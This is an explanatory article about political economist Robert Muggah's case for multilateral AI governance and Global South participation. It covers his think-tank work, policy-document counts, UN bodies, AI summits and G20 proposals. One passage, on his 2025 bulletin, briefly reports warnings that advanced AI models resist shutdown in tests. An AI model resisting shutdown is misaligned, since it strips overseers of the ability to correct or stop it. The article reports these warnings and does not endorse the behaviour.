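# Robert Muggah's arguments for global and multilateral governance of artificial intelligence

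## Robert Muggah and the international debate on AI rules

Robert Muggah is a political economist who studies violence, cities and digital security. He co-founded the Igarapé Institute, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, and the SecDev Group, a cybersecurity and digital risk firm in Ottawa. Since 2018 he has argued, usually with co-authors, that artificial intelligence (AI) needs international rules and that poorer countries must help write them. He usually calls these countries, which are mostly in Africa, Latin America and Asia, the Global South.

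AI governance means the laws, standards, voluntary commitments and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. When Muggah took up the subject, the United Nations had no general body for it. By the end of 2026, the UN had a scientific panel and a recurring forum for governments, and four large AI summits had taken place outside the UN system. Almost none of this legally binds governments or companies.

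### Career and interests

Muggah came to AI from research on crime and armed violence. He has a doctorate from Oxford, and an older biography on the World Economic Forum's *Robert Muggah* page lists his field as security and development in cities. He still writes mostly about these subjects. His articles on Americas Quarterly's *Robert Muggah* page cover Latin American prisons, Brazilian gangs, and the guns and money flowing into Haiti.

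The Igarapé Institute, founded in 2010, works on what it calls citizen, digital and climate security and is active in more than 20 countries. Its partners include governments and companies. Muggah has served three terms on the council on the future of cities at the World Economic Forum, the Geneva body that runs the Davos meetings, and has advised on the Forum's annual report on global risks since 2018. He also advises UN agencies, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Inter-American Development Bank.

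Muggah also advises technology companies. His current World Economic Forum biography lists ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Google and Meta among the clients to which he has provided "strategic advisory services" over two decades. All three build AI systems and would be subject to nearly any serious set of AI rules. The biography doesn't give dates or subjects for this work, so it is unclear from it whether any of the advice concerned AI policy.

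Muggah's proposals would affect the organizations he has ties to in different ways. In his most recent long text on AI governance, he asks governments for penalties on unsafe deployment and for safety tests before developers scale up their most advanced systems. Google and Meta would bear those costs. The same text asks companies to make model audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) standard practice, which is close to SecDev's own business. UN agencies would gain work and standing if governments took up his proposals for UN institutions. These ties are relevant even if he is acting in good faith, particularly where he recommends a role for companies or for the UN.

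Muggah also has an intellectual interest in the debate, because he builds predictive analytics tools himself, covering homicide, arms and cities. Predictive analytics is software that uses past data to estimate the probability of future events, such as crimes or food shortages. He writes about its dangers but still believes in it, within limits.

### The Task Force

His main collective project on AI also began with predictive analytics. Igarapé and New America, a think tank in Washington, convened the Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Development in 2022 and launched it publicly in 2023. The task force aimed to generate recommendations for "more accountable, transparent, and ethical AI in Global South contexts", according to the Igarapé Institute's *Responsible and Safe AI* page. According to Muggah's Forum biography, he set it up with support from a body identified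 there only as GIF.

The Task Force had 15 members from five continents. The Igarapé Institute's list includes law professors in Rio de Janeiro and Seoul (the one in Seoul was an observer), a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, a former director of machine-learning ethics at Twitter, officials from the International Telecommunication Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, head of the Philippine news site Rappler. Nobody on the list worked at a large AI developer at the time.

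Eight of the 15 posts were at organisations based in North America or Europe. That is a little awkward for a body focused on the Global South, though where people work is a poor guide to their background or expertise. Chinmayi Arun, for instance, is an Indian legal scholar who runs a research centre at Yale.

The Task Force produced a primer for policymakers and a series of short articles. Of the twelve articles on its page, Muggah co-wrote five, four with Gabriella Seiler and Gordon LaForge and one with Ilona Szabó, Igarapé's executive director. Members including the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola, the former Twitter director Rumman Chowdhury and Arun wrote the others under their own names. These publications are policy advice and commentary. The Task Force could not set standards or bind anyone, so its influence depended on whether officials took up its recommendations.

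### The texts

Muggah has written about AI governance in columns, bulletins and policy papers, most of them with co-authors. "AI and the Global South", a column with Seiler and LaForge, was published on 2 March 2023. According to Project Syndicate's *Robert Muggah* page, the column is about the concern that predictive tools are spreading before the frameworks to govern them exist. An Igarapé bulletin followed in January 2024 and the Task Force's primer, *Responsible and Safe AI*, in April 2024. Giulia Neaher was lead author of both, so the credit for them goes first to her. Also in April 2024, Muggah wrote an article about the UN's first AI resolution for the Global Observatory, an online magazine on international affairs.

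Muggah's emphasis shifted in 2025 and 2026. *An Inflection Point in the AI Race* (Muggah, 2025), an Igarapé bulletin he signed alone in October 2025, is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. The bulletin reviews warnings that advanced models resist shutdown in tests, and tabulates published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity. These range from 0.38%, a group of practised forecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Muggah does not pick a number, and takes the spread as a sign of how little anyone knows.

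The bulletin uses the phrase "Global South" once in its running text, in a call for philanthropists to fund training and research there. The concern in the 2023 column was that poorer countries would import badly governed tools, but the bulletin focuses on the risk that nobody, rich or poor, will keep control of the most powerful systems. The two concerns are compatible, but they call for different remedies, and the second gives poorer countries less of a special role.

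The bulletin is a seven-page overview for a general audience, and its sourcing is uneven. One row of the risk table relies on a Wikipedia article. A claim that machine-learning models have set off flash crashes in energy markets appears to rest on a database company's glossary entry, which is weak evidence for such a serious event. The bulletin is a good source for Muggah's views but a less reliable one on AI itself.

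Muggah is guarded about international cooperation on AI. He writes that rivalry between the United States and China makes progress in AI "all but unstoppable", but he finds several assumptions behind the race "brittle" because AGI is still a hypothesis and useful data is running short. He therefore considers cooperation and shared standards improbable but possible. A 2026 article on his World Economic Forum author page opens by calling the picture of AGI as a race "comforting – and wrong". *Leaders should plan for colliding risks, not isolated crises*, which he wrote the same year, lists AI, war, cyberattacks and a warming planet as the worries that executives name most readily.

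### Binding rules and voluntary ones

Whether shared standards are enough depends partly on whether they are binding. A binding rule creates a legal duty, and some authority can act against those who break it. National statutes are binding, as are treaties for the states that ratify them, though enforcement between states is often weak. A voluntary commitment creates an expectation but no legal duty, so governments and companies can abandon it. They may still honour it to protect their reputation or because it suits them, and it often helps prepare for later law.

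Muggah wants companies to build governance into their operations, but he does not rely on them to do so voluntarily because he calls this "improbable amid intense commercial pressure to be first".

Most binding AI rules are national or regional, and they differ a good deal. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that phase in over several years, sorts systems by risk and sets heavy fines for violations. China requires security assessments and censorship compliance for systems that generate text and images. In Muggah's October 2025 survey, Brazil had a general AI bill pending, and India preferred guidelines for each sector, with regulation to follow once systems were in use. Global Issues' *AI Governance* (2025) adds that China promotes its approach abroad through a Global AI Governance Initiative, which presents China as a leader of the Global South and leaves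 civil society out of the discussion.

Muggah writes that an executive order by President Trump "dismantled" two earlier US guardrails, a risk management framework from the federal standards agency NIST and a proposed AI Bill of Rights. "Dismantled" is too strong. The government did stop officially encouraging their use, but both documents were voluntary guidance from the start, and NIST's framework stayed available to companies.

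Binding international law on AI is rare. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Nearly everything else is voluntary, including the UN General Assembly resolution of 21 March 2024, which makes recommendations to member states on promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The article on the Global Observatory's *Robert Muggah* page called the resolution "a rare glimmer of multilateral cooperation", which is about right. The United States led the drafting, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote.

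### The UN bodies and the AI summits

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. Member states accepted both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 by resolution 79/325.

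The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess evidence but write no rules. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its purpose as giving member states a common factual basis for their decisions. The panel's co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who had sat on Muggah's Task Force. Globethics' *A sense of urgency and the fear of the unfolding dawn* reports that the document represents the consensus of all 40 members, and that it warns of possible "catastrophic outcomes" if capabilities keep improving faster than methods of managing risk.

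The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the arrangement, and it had a difficult start. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes two meetings in New York in September 2025. At the Security Council on 24 September, many speakers called for formal controls on military AI. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, answered that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Eighteen months earlier, the United States had steered the first AI resolution through the General Assembly. On 25 September, the Assembly opened the Dialogue with a debate limited to social, economic and scientific questions. Most of this diplomacy separates military from civilian AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research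 Institute (SIPRI), also treats them as two fields of governance.

Before the first full session, outside groups were still debating what the Dialogue should do. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University paper, that the UN must lead, and they proposed an agenda and a way of organising the talks. The session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with companies, researchers and civil society attending. According to the United Nations, Guterres called for common ways of testing AI systems and assigning responsibility for harm, a child safety pledge, and renewable power for all data centres by 2030. He also announced that more than 20 countries had backed a network to help others build AI skills and capacity. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

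Host governments run the AI summits separately from the UN. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits have no charter or permanent membership, and their declarations are voluntary. Each host sets the agenda, so the focus has shifted from the dangers of the most advanced models at Bletchley towards investment, access and economic development.

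The New Delhi summit looked like progress to those who want poorer countries to have a say in AI governance. It put one of those countries in the chair, but it did not settle whether technology companies would face any rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Cheney (2026), in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*, that efforts such as the summit and the UN panel could help shift power and opportunity towards the Global South. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) complained that the host had grown visibly cosy with technology companies as it pursued investment. The group's campaigners attended the summit and came away unsure where progress on accountable AI could come from next.

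## Muggah's case that poorer countries are left out of AI rule-making

Muggah argues that the few countries that build most AI also write most of the rules for it, and that these rules spread abroad but fit poorer countries badly. He and his co-authors use the term "AI governance divide" for the resulting gap between the countries that set the rules and those that live under them.

Muggah developed this argument over about eighteen months. His March 2023 Project Syndicate column with Seiler and LaForge was mainly about badly governed software, but the three also noted that the debate over principles was happening overwhelmingly in North America and Western Europe.

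Two months later, Muggah and Ilona Szabó focused on that imbalance in their Foreign Policy article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Entrench Global Inequality*. As quoted in the German-language post *KI für das 1 %*, they wrote that most discussion of AI's consequences and regulation was taking place among countries with a combined population of just 1.3 billion. They expected badly regulated AI to concentrate corporate power and help autocrats, with poorer countries especially exposed.

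Muggah and co-authors including LaForge published the fullest version of this case in August 2024 as a policy brief for T20 Brasil. The T20 is a network of think tanks that sends proposals to the G20, the forum of major rich and emerging economies, which Brazil chaired that year.

### Who builds AI and who writes the rules

The brief cites Stanford University's 2024 AI index to show who builds AI. Of 109 notable machine-learning models, 61 came from the United States, 25 from Western Europe and 15 from China. The only developing country the brief mentions is Egypt, with two. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) adds that American AI companies attracted $335 billion in private capital from 2013 to 2023, three times as much as Chinese companies and 30 times as much as Indian ones.

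Those figures are out of date, and the top of the field has narrowed since. By December 2026 the strongest public models were American, and the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, were Chinese. Celso Amorim, a senior adviser to Brazil's president, told a conference in Rio in June 2026 that Latin America and Europe were bystanders in the race between the United States and China (Patrick, 2026, *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race*). Amorim was making a political case for the Global South to respond through the BRICS group of emerging economies, but his description is roughly fair.

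The European Union has few of the leading AI models, yet it wrote the most comprehensive AI law, which is awkward for the claim that the builders write the rules. Its influence comes largely from the size of its market. Muggah and his co-authors cite the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who calls the spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". Legislators elsewhere copy the European text, and companies apply European requirements everywhere because separate versions of a model for each market would cost too much. So a group of countries can shape the rules without building the best AI, provided that it has a large market and officials who can enforce its laws. This is fairly encouraging for poorer countries, but mainly if they act together.

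There is less evidence that poorer countries copy these rules. The brief describes developing countries as "apt to adopt" frameworks from the rich world, but gives no count of the laws that did so. Peru is a partial counterexample, because its 2023 AI law mainly promotes AI for economic and social development, with less emphasis on safety.

Okolo and Raji (2026) broadly agree with Muggah, writing that AI often worsens old inequalities of power between Western countries and what they call the Global Majority. Their agreement is not entirely independent support, because Igarapé's researchers had already drawn on Chinasa Okolo's earlier work.

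### Counting the rules

The main evidence on who writes the rules is a database of 473 documents from 2011 to 2023, which researchers compiled for Neaher's January 2024 Igarapé Institute bulletin, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South*. The documents include laws, strategies, government programmes and statements of principle, and come from governments, companies and civil society. Most were in four existing collections: the OECD's AI policy observatory, an inventory by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, a chart from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and a 2019 academic survey of ethics guidelines. The researchers found the rest through their own searches and the news.

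| Region | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 207 | 44% |
| Asia | 92 | 19% |
| North America | 91 | 19% |
| International bodies | 28 | 6% |
| Latin America | 26 | 5% |
| Oceania | 18 | 4% |
| Africa | 11 | 2% |

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but only 2% of the documents. The researchers classed just ten of the 473 documents from all regions, or 2%, as legally binding agreements. The rest were recommendations, government programmes, national strategies and voluntary commitments.

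Muggah misreported these data in his sole-authored article for the Global Observatory, *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI, a Global Divide* (2024). He wrote that 63% of the documents came from Europe, the United States and China, and 19% from the rest of Asia. In the bulletin's table, 63% is the combined share of Europe and North America (298 documents), and 19% is the share of all of Asia, including China. The T20 brief repeats the error in the phrase "nearly two-thirds". The error makes little difference to the argument, because Europe, the United States and China do account for about 62% of the documents in a larger 2025 version of the database.

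His account of what the documents contain is less accurate. Muggah wrote that most of them stress "human-centered design and control". Two thirds mention human-centred values and fairness, but only 37, or 8%, name human control of technology. (The bulletin's table gives 2.25% because it divides by all 1,643 mentions of principles, not by the number of documents.) The brief nevertheless gives human oversight as its example of a universal principle, and it may well be one, although few of the documents name it.

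Counting documents shows who wrote them but not how influential they are, since the EU's AI Act counts the same as a company's page of principles. About a third of the documents are addressed only to the organisation that wrote them. If the researchers had weighted each document by its influence, the concentration would probably look greater, because the most far-reaching binding rules are European and Chinese.

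The count is also weak evidence of exclusion. A country may have few AI documents because others shut it out, because its parliament had more urgent business, or because it governs AI through general laws on data and consumer protection. Better evidence comes from the UN advisory body, which looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them.

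### The sources and the 2025 update

All four collections behind the 2024 database are Western, and three of them stopped in 2019 or early 2020. As a result, the bulletin showed new documents falling from 121 in 2019 to 24 in 2022 and 15 in 2023. Neaher suggested that most countries that wanted to regulate AI might already have done so, or that the dataset might have gaps. The dataset did have gaps, as the update found 101 documents for 2022 and 98 for 2023.

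Sehajleen Kaur of Stanford University, Katherine Aguirre of Igarapé and Muggah wrote that update, the Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025). *Governance Gaps* covers 734 documents from 78 countries and regional organisations, up to the end of 2024. The authors added trackers from law firms and relied more on their own searches, which supplied 19% of the documents from the Global South and 11% of those from richer countries. The sample search terms they list are in English, so they may still have missed many documents.

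They admit that the database may under-report countries that publish less. They also note that the OECD observatory leaves out companies and civil society. The observatory supplied 58% of the Global South's entries, so their finding that governments wrote 92% of the documents there partly reflects that omission.

Their most hopeful finding is that the Global South's share of new documents rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024. That share depends heavily on whether China is counted in the Global South. The update uses a UN classification that includes China and Singapore, which together supply 51 of its 183 documents. But the same paper calls Peru the only developing country with a binding AI law, which is true only if China is not a developing country. Muggah's earlier texts don't settle how China should be classified. The 1.3 billion people in the Foreign Policy article cannot include China,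 which has 1.4 billion, but a year later he listed China among the countries that write the rules.

The growth remains when East Asia is excluded. Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia together produced 3 of the 51 documents from 2017 and 16 of the 77 from 2024.

The update's table by national income also almost certainly has two labels swapped. It lists 105 documents for low-income countries and three for upper-middle-income countries, but China, an upper-middle-income country, has more than three by itself. As printed, the table implies that the world's poorest countries produced a seventh of all AI policy documents.

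### Misuse and missed use

Muggah argues that rich countries' AI rules fit poorer countries badly because their priorities differ. In the T20 brief, he and his co-authors distinguish misuse, the harm from applying AI badly or maliciously, from missed use, the harm from going without AI that would have helped. They argue that rich countries write rules mainly against misuse, such as disinformation, breaches of privacy and loss of control over AI systems. They accept that these dangers are real but think poorer countries may lose more from missed use, in fields such as health care, education and farming. They also expect rules that stress control and containment to favour large companies and hold back small ones.

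This emphasis differs from that of the 2023 column, in which Muggah, Seiler and LaForge invoked the precautionary principle. They took this to advise against deploying powerful algorithms whose effects are unknown or disputed. A government that followed that advice strictly would miss out on many uses of AI. The brief partly reconciles the two positions by arguing that innovation depends on safety, because accidents and public backlash could derail the technology.

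Their evidence for missed use is mostly about internet access. They note that 2.7 billion people lack it, and they cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that wider access could raise income per head considerably in sub-Saharan Africa. Neither fact is about AI or has much to do with AI rules. Kaur, Aguirre and Muggah later blamed low AI investment in the Global South on slow connections, unreliable electricity, scarce computing power and the emigration of skilled workers. They also listed regulatory uncertainty and weak policy frameworks, which suggests that more regulation could reduce missed use if it were clear. Strict foreign rules are probably a small part of the reason a rural clinic has no diagnostic software.

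Muggah and his co-authors' clearest example of a bad fit is a draft AI bill in Kenya. Its sponsors wanted to require companies to buy an expensive government licence before releasing an AI model. Kenyan startups objected that this would stifle local development, and the authors agree. They also note that licensing was popular among American lawmakers and that large American AI companies promoted it, since it would keep out competitors.

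The example shows that a licence can be a heavy burden on a young industry, but the authors offer no evidence that Kenya's drafters took the idea from Washington. They also do not address a difference in scope. The American proposals mostly concerned the most powerful general-purpose models, and a licence that makes no sense for a small firm in Nairobi might make sense for a company that trains one of those models.

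Their example of a missing rule also comes from Kenya. Data labelers tag text and images so that AI models can learn from them, and much of this work goes to low-wage workers in the Global South. Neaher's bulletin describes Kenyan labelers who faced harassment, union-busting and harmful exposure to graphic material. International AI principles rarely deal with such work. The brief argues that rich countries still treat AI's effects on jobs as speculation, although AI has already disrupted jobs in poorer countries.

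This is a strong example because the workers are in one country and the companies that profit from their work are often in another, which limits what national labour law can do. The authors overreach when they add that labelling could employ more than a billion people in the coming years. That would be over a quarter of the world's workforce, and they give no basis for the figure.

### Do the dangers of advanced AI change the argument?

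Failing to use AI is less clearly the bigger problem when the AI is highly capable. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, Abungu and Iradukunda argue that these systems should matter to poorer countries too.

A pathogen designed with the help of AI would spread beyond the country that built the model, and countries with few hospitals would cope worst. Poorer countries have also helped to write many earlier multilateral rules. If their governments decide that AI safety is a concern only for rich countries, international safety rules will lose support they need.

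The T20 brief doesn't really answer this. It acknowledges loss of control as a valid risk, then turns to the risk of missed use. Muggah gave loss of control much more weight in his October 2025 bulletin. Governments can address both worries by applying different rules to different systems. An app that identifies crop disease doesn't need the same oversight as a model that could help someone make a weapon.

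GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* favours inclusion but also sets out the opposing view, that including every country is unnecessary, at least at first. Few countries lead in AI development, so an agreement among them might address much of the global risk, and other countries could adopt it later. Europe's data protection law spread this way, as did a minimum corporate tax that began in OECD and G20 talks and now involves more than 130 countries.

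This view describes the same process that Muggah complains about but reaches the opposite conclusion. It is fairly persuasive for catastrophic risk, where agreement between Washington and Beijing matters most, but much weaker for labour conditions, police software or access to computing power. Officials in Nairobi or São Paulo know things about those subjects that officials in Brussels don't, and their citizens suffer from mistakes.

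### Whether the AI summits have become more inclusive

Muggah and his co-authors have written little about the AI summits. Neaher's bulletin praised the Bletchley Park summit for "several novel innovations", including Britain's AI Safety Institute. She did not criticise the guest list, which included Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. LaForge seems to have been less content. Two weeks after the summit, *Minding the AI Power Gap* (Gruver-Barr and LaForge, 2023) called equality in global AI governance an urgent matter. The T20 brief later used the Seoul summit as its example of high-income countries setting the international agenda.

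The Paris summit partly addressed this complaint by giving poorer countries a larger role. India co-hosted, and people from over 100 countries took part, according to the official statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, which also lists bridging digital divides among the summit's aims. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports that President Macron and his AI envoy opened with a call for inclusivity. Some 60 participants signed the statement, but Britain and the United States, the leading AI power, refused (Torchio, *The Paris Summit*, 2025).

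Muggah's only comment on the Paris summit appears to be one sentence in the 2025 update, which he wrote with Kaur and Aguirre. They took the summit as a sign that developing countries could grow more dependent on AI that richer countries design and regulate. He does not seem to have commented publicly on New Delhi.

The New Delhi summit went further than Paris in turning the AI summits towards development. It treated AI as a way to narrow digital divides, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), which is close to putting missed use on the agenda. More than 100 countries and 20 heads of state and government attended, according to Mishra's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (2026).

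Not everyone from outside the usual powers wanted faster adoption. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Devex that she didn't see why the technology couldn't slow down (*The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, 2026). Muggah's argument tends to treat the Global South as having one set of priorities, when it has several.

A summit in a poorer country can still leave out most of the people whom AI affects there. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) credit India with a less Western-centric agenda but report criticism that companies had captured the summit and that organisers had physically excluded civil society. *AI Impact Summit* (2026), a column from the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, questions what the official slogan of welfare and happiness for all meant in practice.

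The New Delhi summit changed little about the rules themselves. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted this during the summit and recommended smaller and regional meetings instead. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) left it to the UN's Global Dialogue to turn the summit's principles into enforceable standards. The Dialogue met that July. Later that month, in The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker made an argument close to Muggah's original complaint. Schoemaker argued that countries with limited capacity were under pressure to pick an American, Chinese or UN-led model of governance when they should be shaping their own, and recommended that they work together regionally.

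## The institutions Muggah proposes, from the UN to the G20

Muggah has changed his remedy for this imbalance several times. In 2018 he wanted the UN to learn more about new technology and bring people together. In early 2024 he raised the idea of a world agency for AI. A few months later he and his co-authors rejected a single agency and took their requests to the G20.

### The 2018 plan for the UN

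The first plan appeared when UN Secretary-General António Guterres was about to publish a strategy on new technologies. Muggah and Kavanagh, in *6 ways to ensure AI and new tech works for – not against – humanity*, an article for the World Economic Forum, suggested how the UN could act on it. AI was one of several technologies they had in mind. They offered six "nudges", some of them already in the strategy:

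1. The UN should learn more about new technologies, with help from an innovation lab and a technology envoy.
2. UN agencies should bring the discussion to all member states and pass on what has worked elsewhere.
3. The UN should take stock of existing rules and voluntary codes, support the promising ones and revive neglected ones that are still relevant.
4. It should help states with malicious uses that threaten peace, such as cyberattacks, and with autonomous weapons and biotechnology.
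5. It should study the effects on development and human rights, including jobs and privacy.
6. It should work more skilfully with technology companies, because they set the pace.

These proposals would not give the UN new powers. Muggah and Kavanagh wrote that its rule-making bodies "cannot and most likely should not take the lead" on every technology. They called their list conservative, explaining that member states had little appetite for big new agendas and some major donors were retreating.

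The UN did get a technology envoy, though Guterres had the idea first. The article also treats poorer countries mostly as places that need know-how. Muggah later argued that these countries should help write the rules.

### One agency or many institutions

By April 2024 Muggah was more ambitious, and in an article he wrote alone for the Global Observatory he called more global regulation "essential", including a potential agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In August he, Gordon LaForge and Gabriella Seiler wrote in their brief for T20 Brasil that a single global agency or treaty would be "both insufficient and politically impossible". They expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions and agreements with no single body in charge.

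The IAEA and the IPCC do very different jobs. States sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA, whose inspectors check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The agency can report violators to the UN Security Council. In return, members get help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The IPCC, which does no inspections, assesses published research on climate change and reports to governments, which decide what to do in separate negotiations.

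An AI body like the IPCC would need only experts, a modest budget and governments willing to read its reports. A body like the IAEA would need access to data centres and models, and agreement on what is forbidden. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence doubted that AI is closely comparable to nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the advisory body expected AI weapons to be neither. States also control much of the material and infrastructure for nuclear technology, while companies hold many of the most powerful AI systems.

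Muggah's two texts of 2024 are partly compatible. A scientific panel fits easily into a regime complex. An inspectorate for the most powerful models could fit too, because the brief rules out only a single body that does everything. The phrase "politically impossible" is harder to reconcile with an inspectorate, because if governments will not sign a treaty on AI, they are unlikely to let inspectors in.

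The brief lists the April article in its references but does not mention that Muggah suggested an agency there. Because the brief has three authors, it is hard to tell how far Muggah himself had changed his mind. He gave the agency only half a sentence in April, which suggests that he was proposing it tentatively.

His advice on national government changed in the same way. In April he recommended national AI authorities with cabinet-level heads, but in August he and his co-authors warned that one central agency might be unable to oversee a technology that affects defence, health care and labour.

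The August position was more politically realistic. A month later the advisory body reported that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It added that this could change if uncontrollable systems became foreseeable, if developers released systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. It also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. It proposed that experts monitor for such threats, which is sensible, but their warnings will help only if governments can act on them quickly.

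### Three requests to the G20

The T20 brief recommended that the G20 issue a declaration, hold a meeting of ministers and create a new forum. In New America's *Bridging the AI Governance Divide* (2024), LaForge explained the choice of the G20: Brazil held the presidency, South Africa was next, and the members include the most influential countries of both North and South.

The G20 also has limited membership. It includes the big emerging economies but not most of the poorest countries, although the African Union has a seat. The G20's 2019 AI principles were one of the seven initiatives the advisory body looked at when it counted the countries left out of such initiatives.

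For the declaration, G20 governments would negotiate a statement of goals for AI governance that reflected the priorities of the group's Global South members, and would involve companies and civic groups. The authors accepted that it need not be binding, but thought it could still set the agenda and encourage countries to adapt global practice to local conditions. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text, and the next presidency can ignore it.

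The ministers responsible for digital policy would meet to discuss shared policy frameworks and ways to train officials, as finance ministers met after the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison makes the proposal sound more substantial than it is. G20 governments followed up the financial crisis by creating the Financial Stability Board, a standing body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, while a discussion of policy and training could easily produce only a communiqué.

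The third request was for an Equitable AI Development Forum, where countries would invest together in datasets and in computing power for training and running models. They could also use it to design regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out new technology) and to connect researchers. Companies and foundations would help fund it. The forum was modeled partly on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which pools money to buy vaccines for poor countries.

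The Forum is the most useful of the three ideas but also the most likely to fail for lack of money. The authors give no budget and name no contributors. Gavi is also an imperfect model, because a vaccine is a standard product that works much the same everywhere. Computing power is a running cost, the chips go out of date within years, and the users need reliable electricity and trained engineers.

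The advisory body also proposed a global fund for AI that would draw on lessons from Gavi, but the body promised less. It noted that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models, and it thought it unrealistic to offer them computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. A modest fund could pay for shared machines to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language, and for datasets that no company has a commercial reason to build. A Forum on that scale seems feasible.

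### What the G20 did next

Brazil delivered something close to the declaration and the ministers' meeting. G20 digital ministers met in Maceió on 13 September 2024, with AI for "inequalities reduction" on the agenda. They warned that AI could widen the digital divide and called for cooperation on training and technology transfer (heise online's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*). Renata Mielli, Brazil's negotiator, said that countries including China and the United States had disagreed on some points, but that the members eventually agreed that the richest countries should work together to reduce the imbalance in AI development (Business Standard's *G20 nations agree to fight disinformation and set up AI guidelines*).

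Muggah and his co-authors probably had little influence on this. New America announced their brief on 28 August, just over two weeks before the meeting, and governments usually negotiate such texts for months. Brazil's government and the authors seem to have wanted the same thing.

South Africa's G20 presidency came closest to the proposed Forum. The G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development* (2025), a chair's statement, describes an AI for Africa Initiative that the African Union developed with the presidency. The initiative aims to give African countries better access to computing power, training, datasets and infrastructure. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, also set up a facility to help governments write AI policy.

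G20 leaders welcomed the initiative in their Johannesburg declaration that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 leaders adopted declaration in South Africa summit*. The United States boycotted the summit. Contributions to the initiative are voluntary, so it has the same weakness as the Forum.

The United States then assumed the G20 presidency and took the opposite position. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to build new institutions for governing AI. Canada had signalled it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

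All the G20 members endorsed the American text, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The non-binding *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) favour rules for each sector over new AI regulators. Ministers also agreed on other subjects, including technical training, intellectual property and supply chains, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). To spread the benefits of AI, they promised to promote access to AI skills, which is worthwhile but much cheaper than providing shared computing.

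Some of this is compatible with the T20 brief. Muggah and his co-authors also doubted that one national agency could oversee all of AI, and they objected to costly licences for small firms. Their Forum would share resources without regulating anyone, so a rule against new regulators doesn't exclude it. The larger problem is that the G20's priorities on AI depend heavily on the host country. In two years, its ministers' focus shifted from reducing inequality in AI to discouraging new regulators.

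G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. According to Ceballos (2026), in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, local experts think AI may be a major topic. In July, sources had lower expectations for the summit as a whole, telling Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had hollowed out the agenda.

### How the proposals compare with the UN's

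The advisory body made seven recommendations in September 2024. Muggah and his co-authors had already made suggestions similar to most of them, though usually in a sentence or two.

| Advisory body's recommendation | Nearest idea in Muggah's texts |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Agency modelled on the IPCC (April 2024) |
| Twice-yearly policy dialogue | Discussion among all UN member states (2018) |
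| Exchange for technical standards | Stocktaking of existing rules and codes (2018) |
| Network of centres offering training, computing and data | Networks of universities and researchers (T20 brief) |
| Global fund for AI | Pooled funding on the Gavi model (T20 brief) |
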